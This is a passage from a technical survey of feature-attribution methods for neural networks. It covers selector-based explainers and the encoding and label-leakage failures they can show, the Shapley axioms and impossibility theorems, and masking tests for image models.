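L2X picked ten words from each film review, out of an average of 231, to explain a network with 90% test accuracy. Chen and colleagues then ran the network on those ten words alone, with the rest replaced by zeros, and its answer matched its original answer for 90.8% of the reviews. For a network that reads reviews sentence by sentence, one sentence preserved the answer in about 85% of cases. For images of handwritten 3s and 8s, four of the 49 patches preserved the answer in 95.8% of cases.

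They also showed the ten words to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers judged the review as the model did in 84.4% of cases, and in 77.4% when they saw one sentence. An earlier study found 83.3% for people who read the whole review. The test used 500 reviews, but Chen and colleagues left out those that seemed neutral from the selected words, which could raise the figure. They give these results only for L2X, so the test doesn't show whether its words help people more than another method's would.

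### Letting the number vary

L2X picks the same number of features for every input, although one word may be enough to classify a short review, while a long one may need twenty. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar presented in 2019, selects each feature separately, so the number can vary. Its selector assigns each feature a probability and includes it in the predictor's input with that probability. The training objective subtracts a penalty for each included feature, so a feature is worth including only if it improves the prediction by more than the penalty. INVASE estimates its gradients from random trials, which is slow. In Ellinson and colleagues' tests with 10,000 training examples, it took 79 minutes and L2X took 3 seconds.

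Rate-distortion explanations, which Macdonald and colleagues proposed in 2019, keep some features and replace the others with random noise. They then measure the distortion, the average squared change in the model's output, which doesn't require a predictor. The explanation is the smallest set of kept features that holds the distortion below a chosen limit. Because finding this set exactly is computationally hard, the method gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and minimizes the distortion plus a penalty on the weights.

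For "not good", the noise can be a coin flip that shows or hides a word. If "not" stays and "good" varies, the output is 0.40 or 0.20, so the distortion is 0.02. If only "good" stays, the distortion is 0.245, which is again worse than the 0.155 from letting both words vary. With a distortion limit of 0.05, the explanation is "not".

### When the position gives the answer away

Training the selector and predictor together allows a failure called encoding. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and two corner pixels have the same shade of grey in every image. The selector receives the whole image, identifies its class, and reveals pixel 1 for class A or pixel 2 for class B. The predictor learns to predict A when pixel 1 is visible and B when pixel 2 is. Its predictions are always correct, but the explanation given to the user is a corner pixel that looks the same in both classes.

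The lower bound still holds here, but it applies to the information that the picked features' positions and values together provide about the class, because the predictor's input contains both. Together they provide 1 bit, although the values alone provide none.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784 pixels. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3, so L2X can encode the digit in its choice of pixel.

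They also proved that the joint objective rewards encoding. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector with a penalty for each picked feature does best by picking at most one. It can assign a different position to each class, so the position alone is enough for a perfect prediction, and any further feature adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. When the class is uncertain, the positions can encode probabilities. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, and each pair can stand for a different list of class probabilities.

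The proof describes the best possible result, which training may not reach. INVASE picked much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimization. A code between selector and predictor could not explain the 90.8% that Chen and colleagues reported for film reviews, because they gave the ten selected words to the original network, not to the predictor. But nearly all the other words in those reviews were blanked out, so the inputs were off-distribution for that network.

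### Features that decide which others matter

Joint training can also leave out a feature that the decision depends on. For patients with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death when the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when the level is normal. A selector can check the troponin level and then show the predictor only the scan or only the X-ray. Since that choice already indicates whether troponin is abnormal, showing troponin too would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint objective favours leaving out such features whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of features.

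They tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one feature decides which group of other features determines the label. That feature matters for every example, but L2X picked it for only 24% to 62% of examples and INVASE for 38% to 47%. In theory, neither method should ever pick it. INVASE sometimes did because its training was incomplete, and L2X did because it had to pick a fixed number of features, which sometimes left room for it.

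### An evaluator trained on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the class while a coin flip hides or shows each feature. These masks don't depend on the input, so they provide no information about the class. In the two-class example, pixel 1 is visible in half of the images of each class, so EVAL-X learns to give both classes a probability of 0.5 when only that pixel is visible. With enough training and data, EVAL-X gives the true probability of the class for any set of visible values.

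REAL-X, a replacement for L2X and INVASE, trains its selector against a predictor that learns only from random masks and so can't adapt to the selector's choices. BASE-X, built for comparison, uses the same optimization procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly, to check that any improvement in REAL-X comes from training them separately.

| Method | Examples where it picked the deciding feature | Digit accuracy, own predictor | Digit accuracy, EVAL-X |
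|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 96.0% | 11.4% |

For the digits, Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept each method's own accuracy within 5% of the full network's. L2X needed only one pixel under this rule, because encoding kept its accuracy high. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell to about that of always guessing the most common digit.

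On the artificial data, EVAL-X separated the methods much less clearly. On one dataset, REAL-X always picked the feature that controls the decision and L2X picked it for only 24.3% of examples, yet their EVAL-X accuracies were 68.6% and 68.4%. Two methods can therefore score about the same even when one misses that feature far more often. On the same dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

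The chest X-ray test asked whether the heart was enlarged. Using the areas L2X selected, L2X's own predictor was right for 75.0% of the images, but EVAL-X was right for only 54.0%, which is close to chance. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X was more accurate with REAL-X's selections. They also showed two radiologists the areas each method had selected on 50 X-rays and asked them to rank the methods by how sufficient the areas were for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

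These rankings are good evidence that REAL-X's selections look medically sensible. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the radiologists judged what a doctor would need rather than what a network had used. REAL-X can also learn from the diagnoses in the data, and then it explains how images relate to diagnoses rather than how a particular model works. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, observe that researchers often mix explaining the data with explaining a model. To explain a model, one should train the selector on the model's answers, as L2X does.

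(Another way to prevent a private code is to use the original model as the predictor and keep its weights fixed. LTX, which Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) introduced in a different paper called *Learning to Explain*, does this for image networks. The fixed model can't learn a code, but it may still react to the shape of a mask.)

### Explanations that make a class look too likely

An explanation can also give away the label if the program uses the label to choose what to show. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain one class at a time, and they can leak the label when someone uses them to explain the correct class.

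Suppose a program explains "not good" by showing the word with the highest Shapley value for the correct class. If the review is really positive, it shows "good", and the probability of "positive" rises from 0.20 to 0.90. If the review is negative, it shows "not", and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the probabilities in the table are accurate, the average surprise at the correct label is 0.62 bits, compared with 0.72 bits when both words are shown. One word seems to predict the label better than two only because the program used the label to choose the word.

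Explaining the predicted class avoids this on average, but can still make the model look too confident about a particular input, because features that count against the predicted class get low scores and are dropped first. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes and misses the evidence against the prediction.

Their alternative, SHAP-KL, considers all classes together. It applies the Shapley formula to

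v(S) = −D(answer with all features ‖ answer with only S)

so a set of features is valuable if it leaves the model's probabilities close to their original values. For "not good", "not" scores +1.06 bits and "good" −0.78. These are the Shapley values for the log probabilities of "positive" and "negative", averaged with the model's own weights of 0.20 and 0.80. The negative score means that "good" tends to move the probabilities away from the model's final answer. It doesn't mean that "good" is evidence for the class "negative".

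Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. They added features in order of their scores and measured how well an evaluator trained on random masks predicted the correct label. On all three datasets, many of the class-by-class methods exceeded the evaluator's result for the full input when they explained the correct class. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, exceeded it only slightly and only in some cases. These two methods can't leak the label on average, so their excess must come from errors in the evaluator. The excess was larger for the other methods, and leakage is the likelier explanation for most of the difference.

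The results were mixed when the predicted class was used instead. REAL-X did best on the heart recordings, though only barely ahead of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for image networks. FastSHAP-KL did best on the retinal images. LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on the discharge notes, where REAL-X failed to train with any of five settings.

Even a perfect method cannot always produce a single ranking whose top k features are the best k for every k. Suppose features 1 and 2 together determine the output but reveal little separately, while feature 3 alone nearly determines it. The best single feature is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2, so a ranking that puts 3 first cannot have the best pair as its top two.

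### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues defined encoding precisely. An explanation consists of a selection, such as "pixel 1", and the values of the selected features. It is encoding if, for some selections, learning that the selector made that selection changes the probability of the label even when the values are already known. In the two-class example, each class has a probability of 50% given the grey value of pixel 1, but learning that the selector picked pixel 1 raises the probability of class A to 100%. An explanation that always shows the same features can't encode, because its selection never varies.

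The definition also covers selectors that leave out a deciding feature. Puli and colleagues use three independent coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, each with probability 0.9. An explanation that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 is encoding, because the choice of feature reveals c.

They proved that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation without encoding. But if the explanation may show only one feature, it can't reach that score, and an encoding explanation may come out ahead. The middle column below gives the EVAL-X score, the average log probability of the label in nats:

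| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| c, and a or b as c dictates | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a or b as c dictates, without c | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Among the explanations with one feature, the encoding one has the best EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' test, subtracts a penalty equal to 20 times the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the values are known. That information is 0.10 nats here, and the penalty puts the encoding explanation last. An explanation without encoding never scores below minus the entropy of the label, which is −0.69 here, so a lower score means the explanation is encoding. This guarantee requires accurate estimates and a heavy enough penalty. With real data, other networks have to estimate both parts of the score, and the factor of 20 can magnify their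 errors.

REAL-X itself failed this test. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures decided the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it picked the deciding picture and left out the colour in every image. Training the predictor separately therefore prevents arbitrary codes like the grey corner pixels, but the choice between informative features can still depend on a feature that the explanation leaves out. EVAL-X scores can also mislead on text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built encoding explanations for film reviews, and these explanations scored well on EVAL-X.

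In 2024 they also tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases it gave the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

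### Hiding the gaps

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues published in 2026, again trains the selector and predictor together but makes it harder for the predictor to tell which features are missing. They showed that a missing feature can carry information even when different branches don't use different features. If a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C, the selector can hide the temperature on colder days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means no sales. The explanation then omits the temperature on those days, although the prediction depends entirely on it.

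Hide&Seek fills each gap with a random value of the same feature from the data, so the predictor can't simply look for zeros. The selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the predictor sees

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

where x̂ is the random value. The weights change smoothly, so gradients can pass through them without the Gumbel-softmax. A penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks learn to predict well before they have to economize on features.

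Ellinson and colleagues proved that leakage is impossible if every weight is exactly 0 or 1 and the random values come from the conditional draw, which takes the visible features into account. But when they ran the method, they drew each value independently, so unusual combinations could still reveal a replacement. They also allowed weights between 0 and 1 and treated a feature with a weight of 0.4 as unimportant, although 40% of its value still reached the predictor.

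This didn't cause visible leakage in their tests. On three artificial datasets with a deciding feature, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both picked that feature in a median of 100% of examples, L2X in about 58% and INVASE in about 51%. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the important features. It did less well on credit-card customer data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels, where 28% to 39% of the features it picked in the three switching tasks were irrelevant. It still balanced hits and errors better there than INVASE or REAL-X.

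Ellinson and colleagues also object that a predictor trained on random masks may do poorly when very few features are visible. When they increased REAL-X's penalty, its selections became sparser and its predictions got worse. They suggest training on random masks as a likely cause, but they didn't test it separately. This explanation is plausible for images, because if a coin flip decides whether to show each of 784 pixels, the predictor nearly always sees between 350 and 434 of them in training, and never close to one.

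EVAL-X trains on the same kind of masks, so its score of 11.4% for L2X comes from an evaluator trained on virtually no images with one visible pixel. The conclusion about L2X is still convincing, because a single background pixel can hardly identify a digit. Smaller score differences between methods that select different numbers of pixels are less certain. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate networks, one for each possible set of visible features, and found only small differences. But those datasets had only 11 features, so random masks cover all 2,048 possible sets during training.

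## What has been proved about attribution scores

The comparison of L2X with REAL-X relied on an evaluator that was a trained network and could be wrong. A proof does not depend on an evaluator, because it starts from a definition and holds for every model the definition covers. But the definition may not match what the user wants to know.

### Four axioms with one solution

Only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions, usually called axioms. They apply to the table v(S), which lists the model's output for each set S of visible features:

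- Completeness: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither get equal scores.
- Linearity: if one table is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes v scores zero.

The proof breaks the table into simple pieces. For a nonempty set T of features, let u_T(S) be 1 if S contains all of T and 0 otherwise. In u_T, the features outside T are null, so they score zero. The features in T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and since the total is 1, each scores 1/|T|. Every table can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of these pieces, so linearity determines its scores.

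For "not good" the pieces are

v = 0.50 − 0.10·u(not) + 0.40·u(good) − 0.60·u(both)

Splitting the last piece equally gives the familiar −0.40 and +0.10.

If any one axiom is dropped, other scores satisfy the rest. Without symmetry, one could always reveal "not" first and report −0.10 and −0.20. Without the null-feature axiom, each word could get −0.15. Without linearity, one could shrink the scores from one-at-a-time removal to the right total, which gives −0.23 and −0.07. Without completeness, coin-flip averages qualify. If the output is 1 only when three features are all visible, these averages give each feature ¼, while Shapley values give ⅓.

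### What the axioms leave open

The axioms govern how scores are computed from the table, but most of the disputes are about the table itself. "Good" scored +0.10 when v was a probability and −0.08 bits when it was a logarithm, and both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. The null-feature axiom also applies to the table rather than the model, so the conditional draw broke no axiom when it gave ¼ to a feature the model ignores, because that feature did change v. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and want researchers to report those assumptions along with the heat map.

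Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients, which add up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, are the only single-path method that always treats symmetric features alike. But they point out that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and Shapley values are such an average. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ the whole change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

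At the input (1, 1), the straight line runs along the crease of min(x₁, x₂), where the function has no gradient. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. Integrated gradients then give the scores 1 and 0 if a network computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but 0 and 1 if it computes x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), even though both networks compute the same function and the features are symmetric. A trained network will seldom have a crease in exactly this position, but the axioms hold only where the gradients exist.

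The axioms don't ensure that scores show interactions between features either. With a baseline of zero, the product x₁·x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 get the same integrated gradients scores at (1, 1), ½ for each feature. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, apply the attribution step twice to get a score for each ordered pair of features. The scores for (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₁) are then each ¼ for the product and 0 for the average, and the pair scores still add up to the original feature scores.

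### Lines fitted to different neighbourhoods

A score can also be judged by what it predicts. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around the input. They differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether the line has to match the network's outputs or its slopes. One of the eight is one-at-a-time removal, and these are the others:

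| Method | Altered inputs | The line matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | random features hidden, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features hidden, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| Gradient | input plus vanishing noise | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | input multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
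| Gradient × input | input multiplied by a factor close to 1 | slopes |

This explains much of the disagreement between methods. The scores −0.70 and −0.20 for "not good" exactly predict the model's output when one word is removed. When both are removed, they predict 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10, but the model returns 0.50. The Shapley values correctly predict this 0.50, but they are off by 0.30 when either word is removed alone.

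Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear fit over all inputs. For "not good", this lower bound is 0.15. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may contain just one strange input that no user cares about.

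Han and colleagues suggest a sanity check for choosing between methods. If the network is linear, the explanation should return its weights. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass on continuous data. The other methods instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That is a defect only if a score is supposed to measure sensitivity, as Han and colleagues in effect assume.

In their experiment, each method did best when the test altered inputs in a way similar to its own. The researchers explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. A good ranking should leave the prediction nearly unchanged. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, one-at-a-time removal, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the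 plain gradient did best.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad share a neighbourhood, and they turn out to share an answer. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two give the same scores in expectation if they use the same Gaussian noise. The key step is Stein's lemma, which for one feature reads

E[ f′(x + ε) ] = E[ ε·f(x + ε) ] / σ²

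With Gaussian noise and unlimited samples, SmoothGrad equals the covariance of the noise and the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the slope of the regression line that C-LIME fits. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1 with σ = 0.5, both methods give 3.75, while the plain gradient is 3. So someone who can see only a model's outputs can estimate its SmoothGrad scores, although the two methods may give different estimates for any finite number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that neither explanation changes much between nearby inputs.

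### Building scores up from boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. With a fixed baseline, completeness and the null-feature axiom determine the scores of every model that uses only one feature. With linearity added, the scores for any smooth model equal slope times (x − x′) plus a remainder. They prove a bound on the remainder that is proportional to the number of features and the model's greatest curvature, so all methods that satisfy these axioms roughly agree on nearly linear models.

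They suggest that known problems of gradient × input may therefore affect the whole family. The theorem gives little support for that on real networks. A ReLU network is linear on each piece and has no finite curvature where the pieces meet, so they smooth the network first, and the less they smooth it, the larger the bound becomes. The bound also assumes that scores change little when the model's outputs change little, which isn't true of integrated gradients. Adding 0.01·sin(500(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01, but with baseline (0, 0) it adds 5 and −5 to the scores at (1, 1).

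Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from the simplest possible model, one that returns 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Once someone decides how to score boxes, every continuous model gets its scores by approximation, since sums of many small boxes come as close to it as one likes. If small changes in the outputs cause only small changes in the scores, the result is

score of feature j = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ(y)

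where μⱼ is a weighting of inputs that may depend on x. One choice of μ₁ holds x₁ at its observed value and averages the output over all values of x₂ from 0 to 1. For the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), this scores x₁ as 1. But x₂, which the model ignores, scores ½, because holding x₂ fixed leaves the average output at ½. Subtracting that average from both scores gives ½ and 0. RISE has the same offset.

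For ReLU networks, the integral becomes a sum over the flat pieces. Each piece contributes the network's output at the piece's centre of mass, multiplied by the piece's weight. The formula is exact, but a large network has too many pieces to list, and for models with many features Taimeskhanov and Garreau's program goes back to random sampling. Choosing μ also means choosing which altered inputs to average over, so the derivation makes the removal rule explicit but doesn't establish which rule to use.

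### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Suppose a rejected borrower learns that savings contributed +0.4 to the probability of approval, and wants to know whether saving a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using scores of this kind to answer such questions can be no better than guessing. The theorem applies when the method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, and the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

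An example with one feature shows why. Let x be the borrower's savings, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the actual amount. Model A gives the probability 0.4x. Model B gives 0.8x up to x = 0.75, where it reaches 0.6, and then falls at the same rate.

| Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 (the borrower) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

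Completeness forces the score to be 0.4 in both cases, yet a small increase in saving helps under A and hurts under B. Anyone who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart, so they must answer "it would help" with the same probability p for both. They are then right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, which averages to 1/2, no better than a coin flip.

More features don't help. Take any model with the local behaviour you want, and for each feature i add a function gᵢ(xᵢ) that is zero near the input and has any value you like at the baseline. If the method also satisfies the null-feature axiom, this changes the score of feature i by −gᵢ(x′ᵢ) and leaves the other scores alone. As long as the baseline differs from the input in every feature, any local behaviour can therefore go with any scores. (Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no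 method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That isn't quite right, since Shapley values do satisfy their axioms. The theorem concerns what the scores then fail to reveal.)

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. In this example, that means one run with savings of 1.1. A broader question, such as whether every increase up to 0.5 would help, needs more runs, and these could still miss a narrow dip between the tested points.

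The theorem describes a worst case. It requires only that models like B exist in the class, and a trained lending model may never behave like B. The theorem does not apply to linear models. SHAP divides the difference between the model's outputs for the borrower and the baseline among the features, and 0.4 is the correct share for both models. The theorem therefore refutes a use of the score rather than the score itself, but a borrower who reads the score as advice can still be misled.

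### What the user has to know already

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made the worst-case reply more precise by asking what background knowledge would make an explanation useful. They compare the set of models that match the given prediction to the subset that also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random sample of other inputs, the subset can produce fewer patterns of output than the full set. Otherwise, it rules out nothing that the user could observe on such a sample.

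If the user knows that the model is a straight line, its gradient at one point gives its slope everywhere. If the model may also have tiny ripples, like x + 0.01·sin(500x), the gradient is uninformative, because a ripple can give it any value. A limit on how fast the slope can change makes the gradient informative again. For example, if the slope is 0.4 and changes by at most 2 per unit of input, the output must keep rising for the next 0.2 units.

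Günther and colleagues studied SHAP on decision trees. The scores depend on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can give every sampled input a tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, so the scores don't restrict the tree's output there. This remains true for any finite number of explanations. Limiting the depth makes SHAP informative, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, too few to give every input in a large enough sample its own. But at depth 20 the argument needs a sample of about a million inputs, and it guarantees only that the scores rule out something.

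The standard is strict because it counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. A score might still make some models much less likely, but Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their results cover only tabular data. They consider explanations useful for debugging and exploration.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another theorem, with a computer-checked proof in Lean. When two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly copies of each other, equally accurate models may rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put x₁ first for some models and x₂ first for others, so it can't stay the same across retrained models. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked. The theorem limits claims about which feature matters in general, but a ranking can still be faithful to one fixed model.

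### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Günther and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, who object that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Relevance has a logical meaning here. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed.

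A small model shows the problem. It has two on-off features and returns 3 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 4 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output 3, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But suppose a fair coin fills in each hidden feature:

| Visible | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 2.5 |
| only x₁ | 3 |
| only x₂ | 3.5 |
| both | 3 |

Revealing x₁ first raises the average by 0.5, and revealing it second lowers the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is zero and x₂ gets the entire +0.5.

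One answer is that the scores correctly measure how each feature moves the expected output away from 2.5. Another is that the fault is in the table of values v(S), so we can change the table and keep the formula. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With this v, an irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

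The second answer works, but it requires strict sufficiency. A feature that matters in one combination out of a million can therefore count as relevant, while a set of features that determines the output in all but one case gets no credit. The original scores may be more useful to someone who wants to know what usually drives a decision. Still, the example shows that a SHAP score of zero is no evidence that a feature didn't decide the outcome.

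### Why exact answers are expensive

The smallest sufficient set is also hard to find. A small network can compute any logical formula of moderate length, taking on-off inputs and outputting 1 when the formula is true. If the formula is false for the input being explained, the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula is false for every input. A program that always found the smallest sufficient set could therefore decide whether any formula is true for some input, a problem with no known fast algorithm.

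Exact Shapley values run into the same obstacle. We can add a switch to the network so that the output is 1 only if the formula is true and the switch is on. If all features are on in the input and off in the baseline, the new switch's Shapley value is a weighted count of the formula's solutions, so it is positive exactly when there is one. Random sampling avoids this difficulty by only approximating the score, so it can't distinguish a formula with a single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations from one with none.

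Most networks don't encode hard logical puzzles, and *Verified SHAP* demonstrated that exact Shapley values can feasibly be computed for some of them. Similarly, the proof about models A and B guarantees that a network can behave like B, but only measurements on trained lending models can show what share of them do so near a typical borrower.

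## Masking tests on image models

Researchers often compare heat maps for an image network by hiding parts of a photograph in order of score and recording the network's output. If a map scores the important parts highest, hiding those parts first should change the output quickly. These masking tests don't need an answer key or human judges. But many attribution methods also compute their scores by hiding parts of the input, so a test and a method can share weaknesses.

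### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the best-known versions of these tests in 2018, together with RISE. In their deletion test, a program sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A larger area is better in this test, because the probability of the class should rise quickly.

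The toy model's answer to "not good" is "negative", with a probability of 0.80. There are two possible deletion curves:

| Order of removal | Both words visible | One word visible | Neither | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| "good" first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The areas are calculated with straight lines between the points. By this test, a map should rank "not" above "good". Both the scores from one-at-a-time removal (+0.70 and +0.20 for "negative") and the Shapley values (+0.40 and −0.10) do this, and both get an area of 0.375. The deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish between the two maps, even though "good" counts for "negative" in the first and against it in the second.

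A program can also remove the least relevant features first, which should keep the output high for as long as possible, whereas removing the most relevant first should lower it quickly. If a map ranks "not" first, least-relevant-first removal follows the second row of the table and has an area of 0.625. Inserting "not" and then "good" passes through the same inputs in reverse, so it has the same area. Insertion and least-relevant-first removal are therefore the same test if both fill the gaps in the same way.

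Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately filled in missing pixels differently in the insertion and deletion tests. In the insertion test, an oval group of pixels restored on a plain canvas has sharp edges, and the network may classify it as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem because it softens those edges. Blur removes too little information for the deletion test, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

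With these choices, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 on ResNet-50, while LIME had 0.122 and 0.694. But RISE used 8,000 masks per photograph and LIME only 1,000 samples, so part of the gap may come from RISE's extra computation.

A deletion curve can fall steeply even when the map hasn't found the evidence. Networks are sensitive to subtle changes, and Schulz and colleagues point out that hiding a tile can disrupt a network even if the tile contains nothing meaningful. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods and found that integrated gradients caused by far the fastest initial drop, after which the curve levelled off. It connected this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network.

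### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed, uses the sizes and signs of the scores as well as their order. A program hides n random features, adds up their scores and records how far the output drops. It repeats this for many random sets T of the same size and computes the correlation

corr( Σ scoreᵢ over T, f(x) − f(x without T) )

A correlation of 1 means that the summed scores predict the drops perfectly, up to a constant factor and a constant offset.

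Schulz and colleagues used 100 random sets for each n on 1,000 photographs. When they hid scattered single pixels, every method's correlation was below about 0.1, which made the methods hard to tell apart. Hiding tiles of 8 × 8 pixels raised the correlations to around 0.3. The method that removes these tiles one at a time did perfectly when the test hid very few of them, because its scores are the drops that the test measures.

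### The information bottleneck in 2020

Schulz and colleagues used these tests in 2020 to compare IBA, which adds noise inside the network, with older methods. They rescaled the class probability so that intact photographs average 1 and fully hidden ones average 0. Their degradation score is the area between two curves of this probability, one from hiding the least relevant parts of the image first and the other from hiding the most relevant parts first. A random order scores 0.

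They also measured how well each map located the object in the photograph. If a hand-drawn box around the object contains n pixels, the box score is the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the box. They used 11,849 photographs in which the box covered less than a third of the image. The degradation figures below are for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels. VGG-16 is an older classifier.

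| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA (β = 10/k) | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Gradient | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.259 | 0.276 |
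| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

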